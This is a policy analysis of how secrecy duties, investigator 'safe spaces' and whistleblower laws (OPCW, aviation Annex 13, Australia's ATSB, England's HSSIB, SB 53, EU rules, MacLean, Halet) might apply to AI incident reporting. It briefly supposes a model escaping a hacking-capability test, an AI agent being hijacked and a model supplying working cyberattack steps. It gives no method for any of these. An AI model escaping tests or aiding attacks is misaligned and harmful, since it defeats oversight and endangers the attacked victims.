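At the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), information is confidential if the country that supplied it designates it so. The director-general can also treat it as confidential if a leak could reasonably be expected to damage that country or the working of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Confidential information has three levels of classification, and staff see only what they need to know. They sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. A country receives at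 least 30 days' notice before an employee gets clearance to see confidential information about it. During a surprise inspection, a site's managers may cover sensitive equipment and log off computers, provided they still help the inspectors check for a treaty breach.

If there is enough indication of a leak, or a member country alleges one, the director-general must investigate. Staff who broke the rules face discipline. For a serious breach, the director-general may waive the employee's immunity, which allows a country to prosecute but does not oblige it to. The Annex asks member countries to help only "to the extent possible". A country also needs a suitable offence in its own law, such as the one in Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996, which carries up to two years in prison.

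A special commission considers breaches that involve both a member country and the OPCW. It appears never to have decided a case. A company whose formula leaked could not bring a case itself and would have to persuade its government to act.

Under the Annex, the OPCW is also not liable for leaks by its staff, the opposite of the result in *Adams*. The United States partly filled this gap with a 1998 law that lets companies sue the American government for wrongs that OPCW inspectors commit during their work. The government can then try to recover the money from those responsible. An AI treaty could copy this arrangement, since a developer is more likely to admit inspectors if its own government will pay for their mistakes.

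A leak in 2019 tested the Annex. After the OPCW concluded that chlorine was probably used in an attack that killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Douma, a dissenting engineering assessment by one of its inspectors appeared online. The inspector argued that two gas cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from the air. An investigation reported in February 2020 that two former inspectors had breached their duty of confidentiality. More internal documents had leaked while it was under way. The director-general said the two men were not whistleblowers, while their supporters said the organisation had suppressed legitimate scientific doubts. No country appears to have prosecuted either man.

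The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has similar duties but no comparable disputes commission. Its founding statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets and other confidential information they learn through their work. Its inspection agreements with many countries require a strict system for protecting secrets, including procedures for breaches, and the agency's board approves and reviews that system. The director-general can discipline staff and waive their immunity, but a country would again have to bring any prosecution.

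A country can respond to a leak by refusing further inspections, which companies can't do under the AI Act. Iran has repeatedly accused the IAEA of leaking its secrets, which the agency denies. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July 2025, after Israeli and American attacks on its nuclear sites. The alleged leaks were only one of several grievances, but they gave Iran's government another argument for refusing inspections. Proof that an inspector had leaked secrets would give any reluctant country a stronger argument.

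### A draft treaty on superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would need both inspectors and informants. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. The treaty would ban the largest training runs and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. A technical body would monitor AI chips, and inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to them.

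Counting chips would not reveal a forbidden research project, so the proposal also relies on interviews and whistleblowers. The technical body would have to protect industrial and state secrets and offer confidential reporting channels that informants could use anonymously. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, but consider the danger from superintelligence much greater.

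The treaty's governing council would make some leaks hard to punish, because its first members, the United States and China, could each veto any decision of the technical body. If an inspector passed an American company's training methods to Beijing, China could presumably block the decision to waive that inspector's immunity. The United States could do the same for an inspector who helped Washington. An independent disciplinary panel whose decisions neither country could veto would be safer, though both governments might refuse to accept one.

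Informants would face a greater danger, because the country they reported could also prosecute them. An American engineer who sent a company's secret training plans to a body partly run by China might be charged with economic espionage, the crime for which Switzerland convicted Adams. Anonymous reporting would protect informants only until someone worked out who had access to the plans. After the Adams affair, in the European Parliament's *Report drawn up on behalf of the Legal Affairs Committee*, Donnez (1980) proposed seeking firm assurances that Swiss courts would not prosecute anyone who revealed breaches of the EU's trade agreement with Switzerland. An AI treaty would need a similar promise from every member, and a right for informants to settle in another country if their own government broke that promise.

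## How do aviation and health investigators protect their evidence?

Accident investigators in aviation, and more recently in English health care, work on the principle that people speak more freely to a body that cannot punish them. They look for the causes of an accident and leave it to others to assign blame. The law lets them withhold what witnesses told them, sometimes even from a court, and their staff can be prosecuted for leaking it.

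### Why a court may have to go without

After a crash, a pilot may be the only person who knows why the crew pressed the wrong switch. If the pilot's account could support a manslaughter charge, a lawyer will advise saying as little as possible. Investigators may then never learn that two switches were easy to confuse, and another crew can make the same mistake. Keeping the account secret deprives a court of evidence, but without the promise of secrecy the pilot might not have given it. The police can still examine the wreckage, interview the pilot themselves and hire their own experts.

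There is fair evidence that people report more when nobody can use the report to punish them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026), which compares incident reporting in nine American industries, cites a survey in which 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if the law kept reports out of discovery. They may act differently in practice.

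A 2001 Danish law required air traffic controllers to report incidents, protected them from punishment and made it an offence for officials to breach the controllers' confidentiality. The Danish air traffic service received about 980 reports in the first year, up from about 15 the year before. Because the law made all three changes at once, the rise does not show how much the secrecy contributed.

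The case for keeping evidence from courts is weaker. Dr Rosie Benneyworth, who heads England's health investigators, told MPs in June 2026 that protected disclosure undoubtedly improves safety, and pointed to a century of air accident investigation (*Examination of Witness*, TheyWorkForYou). Aviation became much safer over that century, but it also gained better engines, radar and training. The US National Transportation Safety Board publishes many of its interviews with crews, along with transcripts of cockpit recordings, and American crews still talk to it. England's health investigators worked from 2017 to 2023 without a statutory ban on disclosure. Nobody knows what witnesses held back in either case, and nobody appears to have measured whether witnesses say less after a court orders a release.

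### The international aviation rule

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents. A country that investigates a crash must not release certain records for any other purpose unless an authority it designates decides that the benefit of release outweighs the likely harm to that investigation and later ones. These records include cockpit recordings, witness statements, medical details, investigators' analysis and the draft report.

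Since 2016, Annex 13 has required that in lawsuits and prosecutions, before the authority weighs whether to disclose a record, it must be satisfied that the court cannot settle an important question of fact without it. The Annex binds countries and contains no penalty for a person who leaks a record. A country whose law differs from the Annex can simply notify the others.

Regulation 996/2010 made the rule directly binding across the EU. It imposes a duty of professional secrecy on investigators and anyone else who takes part in an investigation. They may still give manufacturers and airlines the information needed to prevent another accident, and may brief victims' families on the facts. A court or other competent authority applies the balancing test. Each member country sets its own penalties, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", so the consequences of the same leak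 can vary by country.

A second law, Regulation 376/2014, covers the much larger number of everyday events that never lead to a full investigation. Pilots, engineers and controllers must report serious risks within 72 hours, and may report anything else voluntarily. Authorities must leave names out of their databases. Governments may not bring proceedings over unintended breaches that they know about only from a report, and employers may not penalise the person who reported. This approach, which the industry calls "just culture", does not protect wilful misconduct or reckless disregard of an obvious risk. Here, too, each country sets its own penalties. The regulation has no court test like the one in the 2010 regulation, but it requires aviation and judicial authorities to agree in advance how they will balance the needs of justice against the need to keep safety information available.

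### The Shoreham air crash

On 22 August 2015 a Hawker Hunter jet crashed onto a road during an air show at Shoreham, in southern England, and killed 11 men. The pilot, Andrew Hill, survived. Sussex Police were considering a prosecution and asked the High Court to make the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) hand over Hill's statements to its investigators, film from cockpit cameras, and the results of tests and experiments.

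In September 2016 the judges released only the film. They thought that disclosing the statements would have a serious and obvious chilling effect on future witnesses and would almost always be wrong. Investigators could compel answers, but a police suspect may stay silent, so disclosure would also have given the police answers they could not have demanded. The judges withheld the test results because the police could hire their own experts to repeat the tests. They released the film because the cameras had been neither required nor installed for investigators, and releasing the footage would hardly discourage other pilots from talking. A jury saw the film at Hill's trial and acquitted him of manslaughter in March 2019.

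A Scottish judge had similarly ordered the release of a recording in June 2015. Prosecutors wanted the combined cockpit voice and flight data recording from a helicopter that had crashed off Shetland in 2013, killing four passengers. Pilots objected, but the judge held that the recording would give experts reliable evidence about how the passengers died. No prosecution followed.

The balancing test therefore protects witness statements far better than data recorded by machines, because the possibility that a court will order disclosure can lead witnesses to say less but doesn't change what a running recorder captures.

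### Three sets of rules on disclosure

Australia and England have their own versions of the secrecy duty and the balancing test, which are more specific than the EU's about who commits an offence.

| | EU aviation (Regulation 996/2010) | Australian transport | English health care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must keep the secret | Investigators and anyone who takes part in an investigation | For cockpit recordings, everyone; for other evidence, current and former staff, consultants and outsiders with authorised access | Current and former staff and members; outsiders who receive material through most official channels |
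| Maximum penalty | Set by each country | Two years in prison | An unlimited fine |
| Who decides on release to a court | A court or other competent authority | The court, but in civil cases only if the investigator first issues a certificate | The High Court |
| What must outweigh the harm to investigations | The benefits of disclosure | The public interest in the administration of justice | The interests of justice, which must also outweigh any harm to patient safety |

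### Australia's two-year offences

The *Transport Safety Investigation Act 2003* sets the powers and secrecy rules of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates accidents involving aircraft, ships and trains. The Act treats recordings of people in a cockpit, or in the control area of a ship or train, separately from "restricted information", which includes witness statements and investigators' analysis.

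It is a crime to copy a protected recording or make an unauthorised record of restricted information, even if the person never passes it on. Disclosing the contents of a draft report also carries up to two years in prison. According to ATSB guidance, a draft may change as new evidence arrives, and a leak could unjustly damage businesses and discourage people from giving the Bureau information.

Under the Act, staff may disclose restricted information in the course of their work, and the Bureau may release it to anyone when it considers that necessary or desirable for transport safety. Regulations must also permit any release of personal details. Parliament and royal commissions keep their power to demand evidence. The exceptions for recordings are wider and include the investigation of any crime and criminal trials of people who were not crew members. A court may therefore hear the cockpit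 recording at an airline manager's trial, but prosecutors cannot use it against the pilot.

A civil court can weigh the interests only after the Bureau certifies that disclosure is not likely to interfere with any investigation. Under ATSB guidelines, its decision-makers should also consider the free flow of information. To admit a recording as evidence, the judge must also find that other evidence cannot properly settle an important question of fact. The judge listens to the recording in private, may forbid anyone to publish it, and cannot use it to decide whether a crew member is liable.

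The Act also removes much of the incentive to leak to a lawyer. If someone bound by the secrecy rules discloses information unlawfully, nobody can use it in court except to prosecute the leaker. H.R. 9477 would put a similar bar on using AI incident reports against the developer.

Witnesses cannot refuse to answer a question because the answer might incriminate them. In return, neither the answer nor anything investigators find because of it can be used as evidence against that witness in any later case, unless the charge is that the answer was false. An employer may not discipline a worker on the basis of a cockpit recording.

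Strict secrecy offences can make routine confidentiality look suspicious. In 2017 the Bureau refused a freedom-of-information request about its search for Malaysia Airlines flight MH370, which disappeared in 2014. A newspaper claimed that the Bureau had warned staff they could go to jail for releasing the material. Creedy (2017) reported in *Air safety investigator rejects MH370 staff claims* that the Bureau denied giving any such warning and said international standards did not expect it to publish everything it collected.

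### England's "safe space" for health staff

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates risks to patients across England. Under the *Health and Care Act 2022*, it may not assess blame or decide liability. Almost everything it holds about an incident is "protected material", unless it is already lawfully public. The ban on disclosing this material applies regardless of its sensitivity or who supplied it.

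A leaker commits an offence only if they disclose the material knowingly or recklessly, and know or suspect that the disclosure is prohibited. A hospital that receives a draft report for comment can also commit an offence by passing on protected material from it, though it has a defence if it had a "reasonable excuse". The Act does not stop nurses from repeating to others what they told the investigators, because it binds only the people who receive the evidence.

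The *Health and Care Act 2022* allows protected material to be disclosed for HSSIB's own investigations and for prosecuting people who obstruct HSSIB or leak the material. It also sets out when HSSIB may warn somebody, which the AI laws mostly leave to an official's judgement. HSSIB may disclose protected material if its chief investigator reasonably believes this is necessary to address a serious and continuing risk to patients or the public. The recipient must be able to deal with the risk and may receive only as much as that requires. Under a similar rule, an official could warn a hospital about a new method of cyberattack without naming the developer whose model assisted it.

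Anyone else who wants the material must persuade the High Court. The Act stops the police, coroners (who investigate unexplained deaths) and others from using their statutory powers to demand or seize it from HSSIB. Ministers originally wanted to let coroners see it, according to MDU Journal's *Safe spaces and the Health Services Safety Investigations Body*, whose publisher defends doctors in legal disputes and campaigned for stronger protection. The Act does not include that exemption. Witnesses may also refuse to answer HSSIB's questions if the answers might incriminate them. This gives them more protection than witnesses have in Australia, but leaves investigators with less information.

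The ban on disclosure can disadvantage patients. Hodge Jones & Allen's *The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB)* describes a client who requested documents from HSSIB's predecessor shortly before the Act became law. The law firm thought she had an arguable right to them then, and objected that the new ban applied even to the patient whose care was under investigation. The Act only partly addresses this objection. HSSIB must publish a final report on each investigation it completes, and may include protected material if the benefit to patient safety outweighs the risk of deterring witnesses. But the report may not name staff without their consent, and a family usually cannot use it to sue.

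The government nearly moved these investigators into the Care Quality Commission, the regulator that inspects hospitals. In a May fact sheet, *Health Bill* (2026), the Department of Health and Social Care promised that the Commission's other staff would still be unable to see protected material. Patient safety managers doubted that hospital staff would trust this promise, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026). Pulse reported that the Commission itself had told a parliamentary committee it was concerned about protecting the safe space between its two arms. The government dropped the plan in October, and the Department now proposes to preserve HSSIB's status.

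### Which parts suit AI incidents

Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and punishment well, because a company will not volunteer its mistakes to an agency that might fine it. American aviation separates the two functions. The space agency NASA runs the best-known voluntary reporting system of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. The American AI laws mostly combine the two functions. In Illinois, for example, the Attorney General both receives incident reports and sues over them.

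A voluntary system could also collect near misses, which the New York and Illinois laws largely leave out. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents harmed nobody. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, a law that requires reports only after injury or major damage will miss most of the useful warnings. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that the EU's general duty to report serious incidents also depends on harm. An attacker could therefore take control of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, without triggering a report.

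Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. They recommend recording the agent's messages and reasoning, the tools it used, what it read from and wrote to memory, and who gave it each instruction. Much of this resembles flight recorder data, and the Shoreham judgment suggests how a court might treat it. If investigators looked into the cyberattack in the running example, there would be a strong case for keeping secret the engineer's account of a manager who ignored a warning, because an engineer who feared the consequences could leave that part out. The candour argument for keeping the logs secret would be weaker.

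Airlines must fit cockpit recorders to large aircraft, but an AI developer decides what its systems record and could keep fewer logs. Wei and Heim warn that firms may deliberately document less for fear of litigation. Besides an engineer's conversation, the logs may include customers' private messages and details of how the model works, so an order to release them would need stricter limits than an order to release half an hour of cockpit sound.

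The protection against employers may carry over to AI most easily. An AI engineer who talks to investigators has less reason than a pilot to fear a manslaughter charge and more reason to fear dismissal. The rules in Regulation 376/2014 against penalising people who report would address that fear without hiding anything from a court.

### Too few companies for anonymity

Removing names from reports protects pilots because there are so many of them. A report that a crew misread an altimeter on approach to a busy airport could come from any of thousands of people. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so if a report said that a model had escaped from a test of its hacking skills, readers could identify the company almost at once. Within that company, perhaps a dozen people would know enough to have written it.

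Even statistics alone could reveal which company reported an incident. If a summary lists one loss-of-control incident in a quarter, rivals may guess whose it was. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend standard categories broad enough that several reports fall into each, with no free text. They also describe an attack in which a competitor files invented reports and compares them with the published totals to work out what another company had reported. Broad categories protect companies but give less detail, and with so few developers they may have to be so broad that readers learn little from the statistics.

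Developers could probably recognise their competitors in AI incident reports even with the names removed. Investigators would therefore have to keep the reports themselves secret, which makes the offences for disclosing them more important than they are in aviation, where few pilots would suffer if NASA's nameless reports leaked.

### Rivals and a missing investigator

Even when AI developers are protected from blame, they still have commercial reasons to stay silent. Airlines compete on fares and routes, so one airline gains little by hiding from another that a warning light is confusing, whereas AI developers compete on what their models can do. Wei and Heim expect this rivalry to discourage voluntary reporting, and note that developers have been reluctant to share technical details that others would need in order to learn from an accident.

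Railways show that protection alone is not enough, even without such secrets. The US rail regulator copied the aviation system and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Some of those withdrew because they thought the system ineffective. The aviation regulator had involved the industry early in designing its system, and it runs other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which hardly exist in AI. Wei and Heim count at least eight such programmes for different groups, including mechanics and flight attendants.

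There also appears to be no AI investigator in any country with powers like those that make the aviation and health rules work. An accident investigator can enter premises, secure evidence and demand documents, but does not decide whether to punish anyone. The EU's AI Office can demand information, but it also enforces the law and can impose fines, so developers and their engineers have reason to be careful about what they tell it. Britain's AISI has no enforcement role but, like METR and other outside evaluators, depends largely on developers' cooperation.

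Giving an existing AI regulator a safe space would be quicker than creating a new body. But the dispute over HSSIB shows why it would be difficult, since engineers would have to believe that what they told one office of the regulator would never reach the staff who decide on fines.

A separate investigator would also change what the public learns. HSSIB keeps its evidence secret but must publish its findings, whereas the American state laws require only anonymised summaries of AI incidents. Copying the secrecy without the published report would give developers the benefit of the aviation model but deny the public much of what it gets in return.

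## Can a whistleblower or a journalist be punished?

Laws in California and the European Union often protect an engineer who takes a secret incident report to a public authority. An American engineer who gives the same report to a newspaper has much less protection, though the newspaper can usually print it. In 2015 the US Supreme Court limited how far a federal agency can use its own secrecy rules to dismiss officials who leak.

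### Whom an insider may tell

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers people inside AI companies and in many other fields. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in the US Congress, would also cover people inside AI companies.

| | SB 53 and California's Labor Code | EU whistleblower directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may speak | Employees | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, volunteers, former staff, job applicants | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
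| About what | Any breach of law; for some staff, also catastrophic risks | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | Breaches of federal law involving AI; failure to respond properly to a serious danger; security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI |
| To whom | Managers, colleagues who can investigate, the Attorney General, federal authorities; for breaches of law, any government agency | The employer's own channel or a public authority | Managers, regulators, law enforcement, Congress |
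| To the public | Not protected | Protected in some circumstances | Not protected |

California's general whistleblower law already protected employees who reported lawbreaking. SB 53 extends this protection to reports of dangers that break no law, but only for employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, that phrase could cover everyone who works on information security or only a small safety team, and a court may have to decide. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies.

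SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, like those in New York and Illinois, excludes a cyberattack that a person directs. The engineer in the running example would therefore have to report a breach of law instead, which any employee may do. A developer would have broken the law if it misdescribed its safeguards or ignored its own published safety framework.

Large developers in California must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and brief their directors every quarter. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel but "reasonable cause to believe" to win a retaliation claim. Someone who honestly reported a hunch might therefore struggle to win a claim if the company identified and punished them. LawAI points out that nothing expressly stops a company from trying to identify the person who made a report. The maximum fine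 for retaliation is $10,000, compared with $1 million for other violations of SB 53, although an employee can also sue for damages.

The EU directive protects more people, including staff of a developer's contractors and suppliers, and a whistleblower's relatives and colleagues who might face retaliation for the report. Retaliation includes cancelling a contract for services, so the directive could help an evaluator whose contract a developer cancelled. Kodama and Chen (2026) write in *Frontier AI safety regulations* that it protects AI staff from August 2026, and only if their contracts fall under EU law. It would probably not protect an engineer in San Francisco, even if the model was on sale in Paris.

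The directive also protects some people who go public. They must usually have reported to an authority first and received no appropriate response within three months, or six in complicated cases. They may go straight to the public if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that the authority would ignore them or expose them to retaliation. A company cannot then sue them for breaking a secrecy agreement, as long as they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach of law. A German engineer could probably publish the finding that the model had supplied working steps for an attack, if the developer had broken the AI Act by failing to report it. It would be much harder to defend publishing the prompts as necessary.

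Developers that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also promised not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks acquired through work for the company. The promise could cover an outside evaluator, and it applies even if no law has been broken.

### The federal bill and the people it misses

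The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would forbid employers to dismiss, demote, blacklist or otherwise penalise people for reports it covers. Whistleblowers would complain to the Secretary of Labor and could take the case to a federal jury if the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days. Those who won would get their jobs back, twice their lost pay and compensation for legal costs. No contract could waive these rights.

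Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but find that it could leave out the staff of outside evaluators. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower for work. A researcher at an evaluation nonprofit is paid by the nonprofit, which may be testing the model under an unpaid partnership, so the developer is not the researcher's employer. Yet the researcher may be the one to notice that the developer published only its favourable results. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, and would extend the ban on retaliation to any company whose contract lets it influence that person's work.

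Congress has dealt with a similar gap in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under the Act, many because the complainant worked for a private subsidiary. Congress then amended the Act to cover subsidiaries. In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014) the Supreme Court held that the Act also covered employees of a listed company's contractors.

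The comparison is limited because those employees mostly needed protection from their own bosses. An evaluator's staff have more to fear from the developer, which can invite someone else to test its next model. Even under the wider definition, they would have to prove why the developer did not invite them.

Another gap is that neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists outside evaluators among the people an employee may tell, unless the evaluator is acting for a public authority. Whatever the truth about OpenAI's disputed dismissals in the autumn of 2026, an engineer who answered an evaluator too frankly would have a weaker claim than one who had called the Attorney General.

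The bill's wording may also leave some of the people it covers unprotected. Where no federal law has been broken, an employee must report a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger to be protected. Gitau and colleagues object that an employer could point to any response, however cosmetic, and argue that the report was not protected. In the running example, the manager could not use this defence after ignoring the warning, but might be able to after ordering a short review.

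Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It went to the Senate's health and labour committee, and 22 organisations later urged the committee's chairman to support it (Grassley's office, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, and it was still pending on 5 November (The Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). A single senator's objection can stop a bill under that procedure (KUNC, *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work*, 2026).

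If Congress does not pass the bill before 3 January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both houses. Half of the bill's Senate sponsors are Democrats, so the change won't necessarily hurt its chances. In Utah, a bill that would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue died in the state senate after the White House wrote to oppose it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

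### Taking a trade secret to an official

A company may still be able to sue a whistleblower who is protected from dismissal. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 removes part of that risk. Nobody is liable under federal or state trade secrets law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets in court papers filed under seal.

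The clause applies to "an individual", so unlike the federal AI bill, it covers a researcher who works for an evaluator. Employers must mention the clause in contracts about confidential information, including contracts with individual contractors and consultants. An employer that omits this notice cannot claim extra damages or legal fees under the Act from the person it failed to tell.

The clause's limits matter for AI safety because much of what worries researchers is lawful. An engineer who reported a dangerous but lawful model would not be reporting a suspected violation of the law. The clause also gives no immunity for a disclosure to a newspaper, does not expressly bar a claim for breach of contract, and does not guarantee that a lawsuit will end early. In 2016 a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss an insurer's claim against an employee who had taken documents to his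 lawyer, because the court did not yet know what the documents were or how he meant to use them.

### Agreements that keep people quiet

A secrecy agreement can silence an employee even if no court would enforce it, because few people will risk a lawsuit to test it. OpenAI's exit terms became the best-known example in 2024. Departing employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and stood to lose nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

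After the news site Vox reported the terms in May 2024, Sam Altman apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI released former employees from the promise. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws were of little use because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

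A promise not to criticise a company restricts more than a promise of secrecy, because criticism need not contain anything confidential. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, publicly accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly, and members of both parties in Congress responded, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Terms like OpenAI's old ones would have penalised an opinion of that sort.

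The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, can act against such an agreement even if it has silenced no one. Its Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In the first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000. KBR had warned witnesses in internal investigations that they could lose their jobs if they discussed their interviews without the legal department's permission. The SEC knew of no one whom the warning had stopped from contacting it.

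Later fines were larger. The investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million in 2023, and J.P. Morgan's securities business paid $18 million in 2024 over agreements that let clients answer the SEC's questions but not contact it themselves. Also in 2023, the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately owned energy company, $225,000, so the rule also applies to privately owned developers. But it protects only reports about securities law. It could protect an AI engineer who reported that a company had misled investors about a dangerous model, but probably not one who reported only the danger. In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements, but no fine appears to have followed.

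SB 53 has a similar but narrower rule. A frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from telling the listed recipients about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act, according to the text on FindLaw. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to copy the SEC's approach. The bill as drafted would cancel a secrecy agreement once someone had spoken, which helps people who already know their rights.

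The prospect of losing pay can also deter employees who have signed no agreement from speaking out. Sayidali and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in shares. The bill would award double lost pay, but courts have not settled whether that includes shares an employee had not yet earned. Staff on work visas who lose their jobs may lose the right to remain in the country. Retaliation can be hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues cite an OpenAI safety executive who was dismissed in January 2026, weeks after objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated, and outsiders have no good way to tell.

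### The air marshal and the text message

A separate law covers public officials, and *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015) is its most important case on secrecy. In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) warned its air marshals of a possible hijacking plot. Days later it sent an unencrypted text message cancelling overnight missions to save on hotels. Robert MacLean, a marshal, thought this was dangerous and illegal. He complained without success to a supervisor and to the department's inspector general's office, then told a reporter at MSNBC. Members of Congress protested, and the TSA reversed the decision within a day.

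The agency eventually identified MacLean as the source and dismissed him in 2006 for disclosing "sensitive security information", a category defined in its regulations. It issued a formal order placing the text message in that category only after the dismissal.

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects federal employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. Unlike the AI bill, it covers disclosures to the press. It has exceptions for classified information and for disclosures "specifically prohibited by law", and the government argued that MacLean's disclosure fell within the second.

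The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two. Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the same Act, so "law" alone in the exception did not include an agency's regulations. Otherwise an agency could remove the protection by writing a rule against disclosure. The government also relied on the statute that told the TSA to make its secrecy regulations, but Chief Justice John Roberts replied that this statute prohibited nothing by itself, because it left the agency to decide what would harm transport security.

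Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, thought Congress had required the ban and merely left the details to the agency. Roberts accepted that leaks could endanger passengers, but held that Congress or the President would have to address that risk. MacLean got his job back in 2015, and the TSA dismissed him again in 2019.

An AI agency would face the same obstacle. H.R. 9477 would tell the Secretary of Commerce to write procedures against unauthorised disclosure, much as Congress told the TSA to write regulations. Suppose a Commerce Department official told a newspaper that a model was helping attackers break into hospitals and that the department had done nothing. If the official reasonably believed the danger was substantial and specific, those procedures alone could not justify dismissal. The need-to-know clause in the FRONTIER Act bill would be in the statute itself, but it limits access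 within the department and does not expressly forbid disclosure. An official's lawyer would argue that it is not specific enough.

The ruling has three limits. It covers only dismissal and other employment decisions, so an official could keep the job and still be prosecuted. The Trade Secrets Act is a statute, and the government would argue that it specifically prohibits disclosing a developer's methods. The President can also order the classification of information that affects national security, and test results on biological weapons would be an obvious candidate. Even then, an official may take the matter to the agency's inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers.

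Congress could remove the protection with one sentence forbidding officials to disclose AI incident reports. Prosecutors need such a sentence to charge a leaker, but it would also take away the official's defence when the leak was a justified warning, unless Congress added an exception. Ireland's AI Act has one for protected disclosures.

### The European balancing test

European judges ask whether punishing a leak was proportionate, even when national law clearly forbade the leak. The leading case is *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg. After a television programme exposed the country's favourable tax deals with multinational companies, he gave the journalist behind it 16 more documents, mostly companies' tax returns. PwC dismissed him, and a Luxembourg court fined him €1,000.

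The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against 46 countries, applied six criteria it had first set out in a Moldovan case in 2008.

1. **Other channels.** Employees should normally go to a superior or an authority first. The tax deals were legal, so there was no wrongdoing for an authority to stop, and the judges accepted that only the media could have been effective.
2. **Authenticity.** Whistleblowers must check, as far as they can, that the information is accurate. Nobody disputed that Halet's documents were genuine.
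3. **Good faith.** Halet had not acted for money or to hurt his employer.
4. **Public interest.** The Luxembourg court had held that his documents added nothing essential or new. The European judges replied that a public debate can continue for years and that further evidence may still inform it. They also held that information can be of public interest when it reveals no illegal act, if it concerns a matter of serious controversy.
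5. **Harm.** The judges looked beyond PwC to its clients, whose tax returns had become public without their consent, and to the general value of professional secrecy. PwC had suffered some damage to its reputation, but no lasting harm was evident.
6. **Severity of the penalty.** The fine was small, but Halet had also lost his job, and a criminal conviction can frighten others into silence.

The Court found by 12 votes to 5 that Luxembourg had violated his freedom of expression, and awarded him €15,000. An earlier panel of the same court had ruled against him, so it is not easy to predict a result from the criteria.

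The fourth criterion matters most for AI because it covers lawful but alarming risks, which American whistleblower law largely leaves out. An engineer in France who leaked the finding in the running example would have a good case on public interest, authenticity and harm. The first criterion would be harder to meet, because Halet could show that no authority had the power to act, whereas the AI Office now has a reporting tool and enforcement powers. A court would ask why the engineer had not reported the finding there. Leaking the whole file would weaken the case on harm, the fifth criterion, because the victim of the cyberattack has at least as strong a claim to privacy as PwC's clients, and the prompts could lead to new attacks.

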